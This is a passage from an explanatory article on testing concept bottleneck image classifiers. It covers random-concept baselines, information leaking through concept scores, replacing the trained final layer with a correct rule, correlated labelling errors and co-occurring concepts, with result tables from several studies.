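The new classifier is as accurate as the old one. Its weights appear to show that a cross is evidence for an ambulance and a light is evidence against one, but the names "cross" and "light" are meaningless.

The general argument has the same steps. Let the activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, so that a = Uz, where z has m numbers. A random table of weights P produces K concept scores, c = Pa = PUz. If K is at least m, the table PU has a left inverse, written (PU)⁺, with probability 1. Then

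z = (PU)⁺c and a = U(PU)⁺c.

If the original class scores are Wa, a final layer with the weights WU(PU)⁺ reproduces them exactly. In the example, K and m are both 2, although the activation has three numbers.

Real activations are not exactly flat, but Srivastava and colleagues prove a related result without that assumption. For an activation of d numbers and k random concepts, the expected squared error in approximating a linear class score is at most

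λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²,

where w is the list of weights behind the original score and λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound falls steadily as k grows and reaches zero at k = d.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with random concepts on CUB-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes with known properties. As they added concepts, accuracy approached that of the original classifier. Bottlenecks with the same number of named concepts, from sources such as Broden and GPT-3, did only slightly better.

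Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts, such as five. With five random concepts and an activation of 512 numbers, the bound falls by only 1%. A final layer that can choose five concepts from thousands has more freedom than this calculation allows, but limiting it to five still makes recovery much harder.

### Extra information in the concept scores

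Properly trained concept scores can also contain information beyond the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that any score above 0 means "cross present", and that g gives 3 to a cross on an ambulance and 2 to a cross on a baker's van. Both scores correctly indicate a cross, but a final layer can also use them to separate the two vehicles, with a threshold of 2.5.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training requires each score to contain its concept but lets it contain anything else as well. In one test, models had to name the shape of an object from concepts only weakly related to shape. An ordinary bottleneck model was right 100% of the time, while two designs that restrict what passes from the concept scores to the final layer were right 29.7% of the time.

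Their repair penalises each score for its squared distance from a fixed target of 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. To measure leakage, they took properties relevant to the task but missing from the concept list, and computed how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the concepts themselves could explain.

| Task | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, strongest penalty | Class accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Class accuracy, strongest penalty |
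|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawn shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB-200 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The repair removed all of the leakage on the drawn shapes but little of it on CIFAR-10. The loss of accuracy shows roughly how much the model had relied on information outside its concept list. Concept accuracy on CUB-200 fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

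A simpler fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the final layer, which removes the difference between 2 and 3 in the ambulance example. A model can still encode extra information through which concepts it marks as present. Training f on the true concept labels, as in the first row of Koh and colleagues' results, gives f no leaked information to learn from.

### Replacing the trained layer with the correct rule

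A trained final layer might compensate for bad concepts, so Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced it with fixed rules in a test on Elements. Each picture showed a single object with one of three colours, four shapes and three textures, giving 36 classes and a chance accuracy of 2.8%. They applied the known correct rule for each class to the same concept scores that the trained layer received.

| How the concept detectors were made | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
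|---|---|---|---|
| true labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| true labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| true labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| true labels, unlike pictures such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| same kind of picture, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| same kind of picture, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
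| same kind of picture, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| same kind of picture, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures showed in the trained layer's accuracy. With detectors learned from dissimilar pictures, the trained layer classified every object correctly, while the correct rule classified only 21% of them correctly. With labels from Grounding DINO, the correct rule did barely better than guessing.

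Average concept accuracy is also a poor guide. Every object lacks two of the three colours, three of the four shapes and two of the three textures, so a detector that always answers "absent" is right for seven of the ten concepts. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, which would explain how its detectors could be right 85% of the time yet nearly useless to the rule. In the second row, concept accuracy is only 70% but class accuracy is 99%. Perhaps those scores ranked red above blue for red objects, but the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was in the wrong place.

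The researchers also compared each detector's direction with a reference direction for its concept. The detectors trained with 25% random errors worked almost perfectly, but their average similarity to the reference was only 0.02. A direction can therefore detect a concept without being similar to the reference direction.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Wrong labels did little harm when they were random. If a quarter of the labels for "cross" are flipped at random, the average label is 0.75 for pictures with a cross and 0.25 for pictures without one. The gap is half what it would be with correct labels, but a detector trained on enough pictures can still learn to separate the two groups.

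Now suppose a labelling program marks "cross" whenever it sees a flashing light. The detector will learn to respond to lights, and more pictures will only make it better at this. Schmalwasser and colleagues express the difference as a condition on the labels. Training on imperfect labels gives the same detector as training on true ones if

average of (given label − true label) × activation = 0

for every number in the activation. In words, the labelling errors must not depend on anything that the network represents. Random flips don't quite meet this condition, because they can only lower a 1 or raise a 0, so the errors depend on the concept itself. But they shrink the difference between the groups without favouring some other feature.

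The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated with the activations, on both Elements and CUB-200. The researchers suggest ranking labelling programs by their average correlation, but on Elements this ranking was the reverse of the models' order under the correct rule. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation (0.142) but scored 4% under that rule, compared with 0.152 and 54% for CLIP, and 0.155 and 78% for DINOv3. The size of the errors matters too, and the models used different training methods. Grounding DINO also learned from natural images, so its failure on drawn shapes doesn't mean it would fail on photographs of vans.

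Concepts learned from another collection may be less accurate on the target pictures, and one can estimate this risk without concept labels for those pictures. One trains a classifier to identify which collection a picture came from, using its activations. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the collections is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 2 when it is always right. This estimate's correlation with the actual loss in concept accuracy was over 0.9 on Elements and over 0.85 on CUB-200 and Broden.

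### Concepts that always appear together

Using the correct rule doesn't reveal when a detector responds to the wrong one of two concepts that always appear together. If crosses and flashing lights always appear together in the test pictures, a detector named "cross" that actually responds to the lights will pass the concept check, and the rule will give the same results as it would with a real cross detector.

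Koh and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem by pasting each bird species onto its own kind of background, then shuffling the backgrounds in the test pictures. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures, and the bottleneck models misclassified about 48% to 50%. Several species share each concept, so concepts were less tied to a single background than species were. This protection depends on categories sharing concepts, so it would be much weaker for "cross" if only ambulances had one.

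Some newer models represent the relations between concepts explicitly. For example, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models the joint distribution of the concepts and passes only 0s and 1s to the final layer. This model can fill in a missing concept from the others, which is useful when labels are scarce. But if it infers a cross from a light, it is harder to tell whether the network detected a cross in the image.

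### Testing an ambulance bottleneck

The tester of a bottleneck model for ambulances should first check how well it detects the concepts, using pictures like those it will classify in practice. People label each picture for "van", "cross" and "star", and the tester compares these labels with the model's scores. The tester should report the share of real crosses that the model detects separately from the share of crossless pictures in which it reports one, because a model that never detects a rare concept can still have high accuracy on it. If pictures with a concept mostly score higher than pictures without it but the cut-off is wrong, the tester can set a new cut-off on half of the pictures and use the other half for the test.

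The next step is to replace the trained layer with the written rule, "van and (cross or star)". Unlike the classes in Elements, ambulances have no rule that is correct by definition, so errors could come from the rule or the detectors. Applying the rule to the human labels first helps show which is responsible. Suppose the rule gives the right class for 92% of pictures when applied to the human labels, but only 55% when applied to the model's concept scores. Then the rule describes these pictures fairly well, and most of the errors come from the detectors. If the rule also gets 55% with the human labels, better detectors won't help.

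The trained layer's accuracy is still worth recording, along with the accuracy of a layer trained on an equal number of random concepts. If the trained layer reaches 95%, the random-concept layer 93% and the written rule 55%, the 95% is no evidence for the decomposition. If the written rule reached 90%, that would be good evidence that the model's concept scores can support the decomposition, provided the test includes vans with unusual combinations of features.

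### What the bottleneck reveals about the original network

A bottleneck trained from scratch is a different network from the ordinary classifier it replaces. When Koh and colleagues probed an ordinary bird classifier for the same concepts, the probes made almost three times as many errors as the bottleneck models did. A bottleneck model's success therefore shows that a network can classify birds through these attributes, but not that networks trained without a bottleneck do so.

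A bottleneck fitted to a frozen network keeps the original activations, so accurate concept scores on the target pictures show that the concepts can be decoded from them. But the weights from concepts to classes belong to the new final layer, and the new classifier can often disagree with the original. On CIFAR-100, the original classified 70.1% of pictures correctly and Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model with labelled concepts classified 52.0% correctly, so the two must have given different answers on at least 18.1% of the pictures. A test of a claim about the original classifier should compare the rule's output with that classifier's decisions, including its mistakes, rather than with the true classes.

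Even if a classifier built on concepts agreed perfectly with the original, that would not show that the original computes those concepts. Gong and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures by comparing the pictures' embeddings with the class names, without further training. Accuracy was 72.89% with the rebuilt embeddings and 72.90% with CLIP's own. This is good evidence that the rebuilt embeddings keep most of what CLIP uses for the task. But enough random directions could also rebuild the embeddings, and CLIP would not have used any of those directions as a step towards its answer.
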